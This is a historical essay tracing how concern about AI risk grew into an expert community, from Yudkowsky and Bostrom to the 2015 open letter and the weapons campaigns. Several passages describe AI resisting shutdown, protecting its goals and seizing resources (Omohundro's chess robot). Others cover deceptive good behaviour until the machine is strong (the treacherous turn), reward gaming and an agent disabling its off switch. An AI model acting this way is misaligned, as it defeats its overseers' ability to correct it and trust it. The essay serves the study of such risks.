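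Fermi, however, had calculated that the pile would reach the critical point between layers 56 and 57. Nobody in 2008 knew how to measure *k* for a computer program, and *k* might fall as the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no "precisely confirmed theory" to calculate from. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but offered this as an opinion.

A sudden jump would do no harm if the machine's goals matched people's. Yudkowsky argued that they would not match by default, and used a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard as his example. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and gestures, and then building what they had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that a program able to tell smiles from frowns might also classify a tiny picture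 of a smiling face as a smile. The machine would appear to work well while it was weak, because it could obtain smiles only by pleasing people. Once it became very powerful, it could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, and its programmers could no longer correct it.

Hibbard replied that his design also let people's expressions of agreement shape what the machine recognised as happiness. That would help as long as the machine still depended on their answers. Wiener had warned in 1960 about machines with the wrong purpose, but Yudkowsky added a reason tests might not reveal the mistake.

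In *The basic AI drives* (2008), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why such a machine might resist correction. He argued that even a harmless-sounding goal can lead to harmful behaviour, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

1. The robot compares possible actions by how many games it expects to win.
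2. If someone switches it off, it will win no more games. It therefore has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.
3. More computing power, energy and money would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever owns them now.
4. If someone gave it a different goal, it would stop trying to win at chess. Judged by its present goal, that is a bad outcome, so it has a reason to protect the goal from change.

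The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them. The argument also answers Samuel's objection to Wiener that a machine has no will of its own, because the chess robot needs only the goal its makers gave it and enough intelligence to recognize obstacles to it.

That last requirement excludes every chess program of 2008, since none could represent its own off switch or make plans about it. A capable machine might also gain more by cooperating with people than by robbing them. Mark Waser, who also worked on general AI, went further and argued the same year that intelligent behaviour naturally tends towards ethics. These arguments are less reassuring for more powerful machines, because a machine far more capable than people would have less reason to trade with them.

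Members of the network disagreed about whether one machine could get so far ahead. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist and research associate of the Oxford institute, debated this with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they had started two years earlier. Hanson expected improvements to come from many competing teams that would trade with and learn from one another. On that view, intelligent machines could still transform the world quickly, but no single project would suddenly control it.

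### The case for research alone

Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume sorts ways of reducing risk by how many people must cooperate.

- A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group refuses to take part. Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies usually falls into this class, and Yudkowsky considered such strategies unworkable.
- A majority strategy needs most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's governments. It can succeed, but only after people have spent decades building a movement, and partly by luck. Yudkowsky warned that history books concentrate on the few movements that had an effect.
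- A local strategy needs one group with enough talent, determination and money for a particular task.

Yudkowsky's argument for a local strategy assumes a sudden jump, in which the first AI to cross some threshold, such as the point at which its self-improvement takes off, could overcome all opposition before anyone built another. If that AI were hostile, it could kill everyone. A law that most developers obeyed would not prevent this, because one careless team could cause it. But a friendly AI that crossed the threshold first might be able to stop later, hostile ones. A single group could therefore protect everyone if it got the design right on its first attempt and finished before less careful groups did. Yudkowsky thought raising a hundred million dollars for this would be hard, but vastly easier than bringing about global political change.

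Yudkowsky allowed that progress might be slower. If no early machine could do catastrophic damage alone, most AI researchers could learn from one another's successes, and a majority of friendly machines might restrain the rest. Legislation could help in that case, for example by requiring researchers to publish their safety plans or penalising those whose machines did harm. He still preferred to prepare for a sudden jump, because those preparations would also work if progress were slower.

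This comparison works for engineering but not for political preparation. A machine that stays safe under extreme conditions should also be safe under milder ones, but a technical project does not also build a political movement. Yudkowsky himself said that a majority strategy takes decades. If progress turned out to be gradual, people who had waited to find out would have lost many of the years they needed.

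He also doubted that regulators would have anything to control. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, but computers were already in watches and dishwashers, and he thought people lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI. He worried that faster computers would let programmers build AI with less understanding, without making safe AI any easier to build. Yet he wouldn't argue for limits on supercomputers, because he doubted the limits would help and expected the whole AI community to fight them. He underestimated how much hardware would matter. The most capable systems of the 2020s have needed large data centres, which are much easier to find than computers in household devices.

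If one group builds a machine that determines everyone's future, somebody has to decide what it should aim for. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) made this political decision part of the program's specification. It proposed that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to program in a favourite political system instead. The nineteenth-century idealists who supported communism had wrongly predicted its effects, and a machine with fixed instructions to impose it could not have learned from the result.

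Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objects to this whole approach. Pueyo imagines that programmers have solved the technical problem of giving machines whatever goals they choose, but companies still compete in almost unregulated markets. Competition favours companies that keep as much of their earnings as possible, so the survivors pay less and less to workers, shareholders and governments. Machines eventually run companies whose growth benefits nobody. Yudkowsky could answer that a machine with no rivals would not have to compete, but this reply again relies on the sudden jump.

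### Bostrom's advice to governments

Not everyone in the network ignored policy. Bostrom ended his 2002 paper by recommending more research and public awareness, a framework for international action, and more money for inexpensive precautions such as the search for asteroids. He also thought that, as a last resort, a powerful country or coalition should be ready to act against a threat before the rest of the world agreed.

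Bostrom's most distinctive idea was "differential technological development". He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial value, but that governments and funders could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He argued that they should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that vaccines and sensors, for instance, would be ready before it became easy to engineer new diseases. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly in 2008 when he wrote that friendly AI should come before advanced nanotechnology, because friendly AI could help people manage nanotechnology, but the more powerful computers nanotechnology produced would not help them make AI safe. He noted that speeding up a good technology takes only local effort, while slowing down a bad one requires a majority to act. The research-only strategy therefore kept only the easier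 part of Bostrom's idea, speeding up protective technology.

These policy recommendations did not amount to a policy enterprise. Haas's fourth criterion requires common practices, but this was one author's list of suggestions, most of which applied to all existential risks alike. Its first audience was a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* reproduces a note in which Bostrom wondered whether it might become a white paper for the organisation. In 1974, Berg and the other biologists had named the experiments they wanted to defer and asked a particular agency to write guidelines, whereas Bostrom addressed his advice to no comparable body.

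The network's technical work is harder to classify. Read literally, Haas's definition of a policy enterprise could include a group that designs friendly AI and never speaks to a government. But it would also include most medical laboratories, and Haas was trying to explain how experts influence policy. In Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Singularity Institute summed up its activities as "research, education, and conferences". Education can prepare people for a policy debate, but the institute was not yet trying to start one.

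### Who joined, and why outsiders kept their distance

Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves, each with its own values and methods. The first, in the 2000s, was openly transhumanist. The second grew out of effective altruism, a movement that began around 2009 and looks for ways to do the most good. The third is more recent and pays more attention to how social and environmental systems fail. Many scholars have moved between the waves, and Beard and Torres do not claim that the waves were separate social groups.

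Their account helps explain why the first people to organise against dangerous machines were people who wanted superhuman ones. Some of the technologies that transhumanists were counting on to improve human beings could also destroy humanity. Transhumanists also expected superhuman machines, whereas most AI researchers had stopped forecasting them in the 1970s and so had less reason to worry.

The same background put others off. Beard and Torres write that if the field's aim was to conquer nature and create something like 10<sup>46</sup> future people, most academics and members of the public would probably find it absurd. Some of its methods were also unfamiliar, such as the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random sample from all the people who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion people have lived so far. We would be much more likely to find ourselves among them if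 the eventual total were 200 billion than if it were 100 trillion, so by this argument humanity may end sooner than we think. Scholars of existential risk widely accepted this kind of reasoning, but outsiders were generally sceptical.

The credentials of Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky did not help much. Bostrom was a professional philosopher and Omohundro a computer scientist, but Yudkowsky had no university degree. Bostrom's 2002 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as a transhumanist journal. *Global Catastrophic Risks* reached a wider audience through Oxford University Press and included chapters by Yudkowsky alongside others by established scientists. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, still described the existing research on such catastrophes as modest.

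Unpopular values cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI field had dropped the subject decades before these writers took it up. In 2007 Yudkowsky found that AI researchers did not regard friendly AI as part of their problem. His search of the literature turned up mainly short, non-technical papers whose only common citation was Asimov's laws of robotics. He overlooked or discounted Weld and Etzioni's technical paper of 1994, but he noted some exceptions. In the 2003 edition of their widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned the intelligence explosion and called for research soon. A journal issue on machine ethics had also appeared in 2006, though most of its articles concerned ordinary machines of the near future.

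### Scoring the network

| | The network by 2008 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised expertise | Some academic standing, but little authority on AI | Held by individuals |
| Normative beliefs | The overriding importance of humanity's long future | Shared by a network |
| Causal beliefs | Agreement on goals and the need for safety research, disagreement on speed | Shared by a network |
| Validity standards | Competing views of what counted as evidence | Held by individuals |
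| Policy enterprise | Bostrom's recommendations | Held by individuals |

The rating for causal beliefs is generous, because the disagreement about speed affected the remedy. If Hanson was right, a single careful project could not settle everyone's future, and the main argument for a local strategy failed. But both sides accepted that machines far more capable than people were possible and that the machines' values would matter. They also argued within a common body of work, which the Serbelloni group had lacked.

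Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on how to decide who was right. Hanson wanted to test theories of growth on past events, where data was plentiful, before applying them to machines. Yudkowsky thought history contained no close parallel to a mind that could rewrite itself, so theories fitted to the past might miss what mattered most. Asking experts did not settle such questions either, because the results, like those of Michie's survey in the 1970s, measured opinion. In an informal poll in 2008, mainly of academics who studied global risks, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 percent.

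In the chapter after Yudkowsky's, the Nobel prizewinning physicist Frank Wilczek considered an equally speculative fear, that a particle accelerator might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. He calculated that a collision in the new Large Hadron Collider would involve less energy than a dried pea gains by falling one centimetre. Standard theory also predicted that any tiny black hole would vanish before it met more than a few atoms. Nobody had observed such a decay, but Wilczek pointed out that it was less speculative than the theories that led people to expect black holes at all. Other physicists could check each step of his argument, whereas Yudkowsky could give readers the mathematics of Fermi's reactor but no value of *k* for a machine.

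## 2009 to 2017: recognised experts and shared standards of evidence

In 2008 the people most worried about machine intelligence had little standing with the researchers trying to build it. By 2017 prominent AI researchers had met them, signed an open letter with them and begun running experiments on their problems. One reason is that AI had started to work much better. Another is that the problems had changed, so researchers could study how to keep AI safe without accepting that it might one day kill everyone.

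### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. This was the first time a professional society of AI researchers formally examined whether people might lose control of their machines, as the Serbelloni group of 1972 had met privately. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz, his co-chair Bart Selman of Cornell University, Andrew Ng, driverless-car pioneer Sebastian Thrun, and Oren Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 call to arms. Nobody on the list came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

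AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might succeed, including the prospect of machines that surpass human intelligence, and what challenges success would bring. The members talked by e-mail and telephone for several months, then met in late February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on limits to gene-splicing in 1975. One group worked on long-term concerns and control, another on shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and a third on ethics and law.

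Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel expressed "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about any large-scale loss of control. The first group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Some panelists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to find out how likely its different versions were. These proposals conflict, because it is hard to estimate the probability of an event that has not yet been defined. The interim report gave no argument against Good's reasoning. The panelists seem to have relied instead on their experience of a field whose members called its progress disappointing.

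Horvitz and Selman had picked Asilomar partly for its symbolism, but they saw little resemblance to the 1975 meeting there on gene-splicing. They could fairly say in 2009 that AI, unlike gene-splicing, had advanced gradually, and that the sense of urgency came mostly from outside the field. The panel did agree that research on verifying the behaviour of complex programs would be valuable.

It also led to a century-long study at Stanford, which would convene a new panel every five years. Horvitz (2014) described the plan in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* and listed loss of control as one of eighteen topics. He asked how it might happen and what research could make it less likely, but he also worried that premature anxiety could slow or stop useful work. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote. The profession's leaders now treated loss of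 control as a legitimate question, though many of them expected a reassuring answer.

### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute also faced a critic from outside AI, Holden Karnofsky. He helped run GiveWell, which advises donors on which charities do the most good. On its blog, GiveWell (2010) had called the risks of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed at the subject, but had not thought the institute a good place to donate.

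Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, gave the reasons at length on LessWrong, the forum where many of the institute's supporters gathered. Much of the argument was about evidence. The institute hoped to establish that a powerful machine's goals were friendly before anyone switched it on. Even if the institute had an apparently airtight argument for this, and a hundred highly qualified people had checked it, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts with decades of practice still publish faulty proofs of security, or sound proofs that rest on a bad definition of "security". A proof about an unprecedented machine would be harder to get right, and nobody could test it first. He wrote that complex plans "usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops".

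Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. If a very intelligent machine worked as a tool, people could inspect its plans and even ask it how to build a safe agent. Good had also hoped to learn from an ultraintelligent machine how to control it. Karnofsky improved on this idea by giving a reason to expect an honest answer. A program that only ranks options and shows the result has no goal that a lie would serve.

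Yudkowsky replied that a tool would need much of the same safety work, because specifying what counts as a good answer is as hard as specifying a good action. People may also be unable to judge the answers. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, its users may be unable to check what the protein will do, so their freedom to reject the plan gives them little protection. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator raised the practical objection that once a program answers questions reliably, people let it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same with their chatbots.

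Karnofsky had partly anticipated this. He argued that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent would probably ignore the institute's theory as well, so the right precaution was security to stop people from launching one. Yudkowsky did not answer this objection to the research-only strategy when he defended treating tools and agents as technical problems.

The rest of the critique concerned the institute itself. Karnofsky saw few endorsements from qualified people, few publications and no clear goals by which outsiders could measure progress. Supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned unusually well, but he knew of no achievements that showed it. In 2009 someone had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, which had a budget of $541,080 that year.

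Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, accepted many of the complaints about its management and admitted that it had not tried hard to win endorsements. But he pointed out that a group making forecasts thirty years ahead cannot get quick feedback on them, and that the latest edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook discussed the work of Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Karnofsky was in effect asking for outside recognition and for tests that members could fail, both of which Haas requires. The institute had a little outside recognition but hardly any such tests.

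### Cambridge, *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell

Recognition came partly through universities. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began work at Cambridge in 2012. CSER (2017) lists its founders as Jaan Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price, and the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, connected several of the groups. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes him as a co-founder of both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, and as a major donor to the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

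Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became the standard statement of the causal belief. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine will not become kind merely by becoming clever. Like Omohundro, he expected machines with very different goals to seek resources and resist being switched off. He also described what he called the treacherous turn:

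1. A machine with goals its makers would dislike is still weak, and they can alter it or turn it off.
2. If it understands this, behaving well is its best way of pursuing those goals.
3. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it no longer has that reason to behave.

A long record of good conduct would therefore not distinguish a safe machine from a dangerous one that understood its position. This made Karnofsky's demand for experiments harder to meet and Bostrom's own view harder to refute, because a reassuring test result could always be the product of deception. Researchers could still test the argument, for example by checking whether a machine behaves worse when it has evidence that nobody is watching, but no system in 2014 was capable enough for such a test to be useful.

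Bostrom's discussion of timing drew on a survey of AI experts that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had conducted in 2012 and 2013. Pueyo reports median answers of a 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Bostrom's book became a bestseller, and in August 2014 the businessman Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

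Stuart Russell of Berkeley had an authority that Bostrom and Musk lacked, because he had co-written the standard AI textbook. In 2014 he published a warning about superintelligent machines with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

Later that year Russell restated Wiener's point about purposes in terms of optimisation. If a program maximises a quantity that depends on only some of the variables that describe the world, it will often push the others to extreme values, because even a tiny gain in that quantity outweighs any loss in the others. If people care about one of the neglected variables, they may hate the result. A driverless car that minimises only travel time may take a bend fast enough to injure its passengers. AI researchers could check this reasoning against problems they solved every day. It explains how a machine with a badly chosen objective goes wrong,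 but not why people would be unable to correct it.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded in 2014, brought the two groups together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven scientific organisers. They included Russell and Norvig, as well as both chairs of the AAAI panel and all three founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before. The organisers admitted no journalists and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission.

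The group photograph shows almost eighty people. Five had served on the AAAI panel, including Tom Dietterich, who was now AAAI's president. The leading machine-learning researchers Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton also came. So did Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Vinge and Hibbard, whose smile-recognising machine had given Yudkowsky his example. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also contains biographies of economists, a law professor who had testified to the Senate, a public policy manager at Google and a GiveWell staff member.

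The programme had sessions on jobs, human-level AI, the intelligence explosion and the law. Each full day had more than two hours for informal discussion on the beach, the sort of contact Cross thinks helps an expert community cohere. People who had argued in print for years sat on the same panels as people who had never taken the subject seriously.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that members of the AAAI panel he co-chaired had seen no urgent need for action and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years later, "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently, mainly because machines were finally learning to see and hear. This progress came from deep learning, in which a large network of simple units adjusts the strengths of its connections as it works through examples. The core ideas dated from the 1980s but needed far more data and computing power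 than anyone had then. Selman noted that many researchers had given up on the method and that nobody had predicted its success. This is close to what Haas means by a shock, except that it unsettled experts before it unsettled any government.

Selman also told the meeting that there was "no consensus on what should be done". The biologists at Asilomar had faced immediate risks and could contain their experiments physically. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict the underlying methods, which had many ordinary uses. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a second program to monitor the system.

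An open letter followed in 2015, whose signatories agreed that research on making AI "robust and beneficial is both important and timely" and that useful work could begin immediately. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatures on 11 January, including those of Russell, Horvitz, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's founders. AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter that year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and reported nearly 7,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute later put the total at over 8,000.

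The accompanying list of topics was more specific. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the technical work into four parts:

- Verification asks whether engineers built the system correctly, so that it meets its specification.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system, since one that meets its specification may still do something nobody wants.
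- Security asks whether outsiders can tamper with it.
- Control asks whether people can still correct a system after it has started to run.

Validity and control correspond to the two halves of machine-intelligence risk. The four headings also covered ordinary software for cars and stock markets, so engineers who had never thought about superintelligence could find their own work under them.

Within days of the letter, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied to the first grant competition. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 of them and awarded about $7 million, part of it from the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell. Russell, Bostrom and Dietterich received grants, as did Daniel Weld, Etzioni's 1994 co-author. The grants were small by the standards of computer science, but a young researcher could now get paid for this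 work without leaving a university.

In 2012 Karnofsky guessed that AI experts had good reasons for their lack of concern, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, explained that he had changed his view because of getting to know such experts, the reception of Bostrom's book, and reports from Puerto Rico. He was using expert opinion as evidence, which is reasonable for a donor who cannot judge the technical arguments alone, but this evidence is weaker if the experts are also relying on one another's opinions.

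### Problems that researchers could test

Dario Amodei read a draft of Karnofsky's critique in 2012. The next year, according to Coefficient Giving, he and Jacob Steinhardt joined Karnofsky, as science advisers to Open Philanthropy, at a meeting with MIRI about its strategy. In June 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt and four colleagues, including Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Most of the six worked at Google or OpenAI, a laboratory that Musk, Sutskever and others had founded in December 2015.

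Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of an AI system. They saw no need to discuss extreme scenarios, which they thought could make the debate needlessly speculative, so they described five ways an office-cleaning robot could go wrong. It might break things in its way, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it if its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might also do badly at tasks that people rarely have time to check, try something disastrous while learning, or fail when it moves from the rooms it trained in to a different building.

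In their first problem, a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Suppose, using invented numbers, that delivery earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, for a score of 6. Going round the vase takes 6 steps, for a score of 4, so the robot learns to break vases. Its designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to think of every other object in the building, a difficulty Weld and Etzioni had left unsolved.

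Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general. The robot's score becomes

*score = reward for the task − λ × change to the surroundings*

where λ (lambda) sets how much change matters. If breaking the vase now costs 3 points in all, the direct route scores 3 and the way round still scores 4. The designer never had to mention vases.

The hard part is defining change. If the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, it loses points when somebody else moves a chair, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that. It is better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. Even then, someone must decide how to weigh a broken vase against a scuffed floor, and set λ high enough to prevent damage but low enough that the robot still does some work.

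"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed an experiment in which researchers train a program to move a block through simulated rooms full of breakable obstacles, without telling it to avoid them. They change the obstacles every time, then count how many the program breaks in rooms it has never seen. Anyone with a computer can repeat the experiment and compare a new method with the old one. Machine-learning researchers already judged one another's work this way, so they needed no new standard for this part of the subject.

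In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. It scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published a set of small test worlds, one of which contained an off switch and a button that disabled it. They tried two standard learning programs, and one learned to press the button. It did so because pressing the button had led to more reward, not because it reasoned about being switched off, as Omohundro's imagined chess robot did.

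These experiments confirmed part of the causal belief, that programs exploit badly specified goals. They showed little about machines able to deceive or overpower their makers, and the possibility of such machines remained the main reason for treating the subject as urgent. The field was also slow to build its own institutions. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, still called AI safety a nascent research community. It had regular workshops at the largest AI conferences but no independent conference.

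### Whether the signatories shared a belief

The 2015 letter does not prove that thousands of experts shared the network's causal belief, because someone who worried only about unemployment or faulty cars could sign it sincerely. Signing also required no sacrifice from the AI researchers, who were asking for more research that they would be paid to carry out, whereas the biologists' moratorium of 1974 had delayed their own work. Newspapers and trade magazines still read the letter as proof of a shared belief, and CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* presented it as a response to fears of AI beyond human control.

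Researchers could sign the letter without believing that superintelligent AI was a threat. Etzioni signed it, but in 2016 he published an article called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He had asked AAAI's fellows when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. Two thirds thought it was more than 25 years away, and a quarter said it would never arrive. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that the fellows had given opinions about when such machines would arrive, not whether they would be dangerous.

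Katja Grace, Dafoe and three colleagues asked directly about danger in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21 percent) responded. The median respondent gave a 5 percent probability that machines better than people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example. The median for an extremely good effect was 20 percent.

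People who find the subject important may have been more likely to respond, so the figures may not represent the whole field. The answers about timing also depended on the wording. Respondents together gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but when they were asked about automating every occupation, the figure was over 120 years. Their estimate of 5 percent is probably no more precise than Michie's "negligible" and "substantial", but it does show that many specialists would not rule out a catastrophe.

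Unlike Michie, Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about the reasoning, quoting Russell's argument about neglected variables. About 70 percent thought it identified at least a moderately important problem, but more than 60 percent thought the problem was less valuable to work on at the time than others in AI. About half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. In answer to a separate question, 48 percent wanted society to give more priority to research on AI's risks, and 12 percent wanted less. Most of the wider field therefore accepted one step of the argument, but opinion was divided over the rest. Later surveys put similar questions to larger samples.

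Belfield (2020), a researcher at CSER, reached a more favourable verdict in *Activism by the AI Community*. Belfield applied Haas's definition to AI researchers and campaigners in general and found "a strong set of shared causal beliefs and notions of validity". The examples include opposition to autonomous weapons and to military contracts at Google. People can oppose both without any view on machines that escape control, so this community is different from and larger than the network behind *Superintelligence*.

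### Scoring the network again

| | By 2008 | By 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised expertise | Held by individuals | Shared by a network |
| Normative beliefs | Shared by a network | Shared by a network, on broader grounds |
| Causal beliefs | Shared by a network | Shared by the network, and in part by the wider field |
| Validity standards | Held by individuals | Shared by a network for present systems, unsettled for superintelligence |
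| Policy enterprise | Held by individuals | Held by individuals, with joint work beginning |

The clearest change was in expertise. Russell, Dietterich and the founders of DeepMind had the standing that Yudkowsky lacked, and they had publicly joined him. The values members had to share also became broader. Anyone who wanted AI to benefit people could take part, even if they did not care about 10<sup>38</sup> future lives. The Future of Life Institute's second conference, at Asilomar in January 2017, produced a list of principles based on that aim.

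The rating for validity standards depends on how much of the subject those standards must cover. By 2017 AI safety researchers could measure whether a program broke vases or disabled its off switch, but they had no accepted way to decide how far those results would hold for a machine more intelligent than themselves. The atomic scientists of 1946 had been in much the same position, since their tests covered only part of their case.

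## 2013 to 2019: from research to policy proposals

By early 2017 the network concerned with machine-intelligence risk had recognised experts and some shared experiments, but it had asked governments for very little. Haas's fourth criterion is a common policy enterprise. A group does not meet it if only one or two members take part, if they publish a statement and then stop, or if they are working on some other problem. Most attempts by AI researchers and their allies to influence policy between 2013 and 2019 had at least one of these shortcomings, so when the network acquired a policy enterprise depends on how strictly one reads Haas.

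### The campaign against autonomous weapons

According to Belfield, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formally began in early 2013 and sought an international ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Late that year, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, agreed to start considering the subject.

In July 2015 Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher working in Australia, announced an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark, whose institute had helped to organise the letter, reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it, including 14 current and past presidents of the field's organisations. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along".

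The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, and that if one major military power pressed ahead with them, others would almost certainly follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would not require costly materials, so armies could mass-produce them and some would reach the black market. The signatories feared that terrorists and dictators would use them for assassinations or to kill members of a particular ethnic group. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The signatories also worried that AI weapons could tarnish their own field and provoke a public backlash.

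This was a policy programme with a definite request and a forum that could grant it. The researchers also persisted, and Belfield describes private talks with diplomats, a widely shared film, and another letter in 2017, when governments moved their discussions to a more formal group of experts. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to stop all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

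The campaign, however, concerned a different danger. In every case the signatories described, someone wanted people killed and used the weapon to do it. Their term "human control" meant that a person should choose the targets. A dictator who sends a drone to hunt down opponents still controls it and could call it back.

The two causes shared some supporters. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists its co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price among the signatories, along with Russell, Hawking and Musk. So some of those most worried about superintelligence had asked governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons before they had worked out what to ask for on superintelligence.

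They did not get the treaty. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, reported that the states most active in developing autonomous weapons were blocking agreement, which they could do because the talks proceed by consensus. It recommended that willing states negotiate outside the convention, as an earlier group did over cluster munitions.

### Testimony, desiderata and principles

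Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute began to advise British politicians on AI. In March 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt testified to a House of Commons committee. The committee later recommended a standing commission on AI that would establish principles for the technology and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee in October 2017. That committee recommended more money for doctoral students in AI, and wanted applicants for research grants to show that they had thought about misuse.

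The account of this influence comes from the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for a national assessment that rewards universities for their effect on the world, so Oxford had a reason to present it as favorably as possible. Even taken at face value, the record shows little influence. A commission that could advise on limits to AI's progress might have dealt with loss of control, but doctoral places and misuse are separate subjects. Testimony from two witnesses to two committees is also far from a common practice.

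In 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn first drafted *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (published in 2018), which dealt with superintelligence directly. They did not want to defend one political ideal, so they asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change the views of people who already hold different ideals. On their approach, someone who now gives economic equality the weight *X* should give it the weight *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) in *Y*, the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence.

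In the simplest case, *f* adds the same amount for everybody. If it adds 2, for example, a person who starts at 1 moves to 3 and a person who starts at 6 moves to 8. They still disagree, but both have moved in the same direction. Bostrom and his co-authors compared the result to a field of arrows that show which way to move from any starting point. They admitted that the method works only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, *f* would be just a long list of separate answers.

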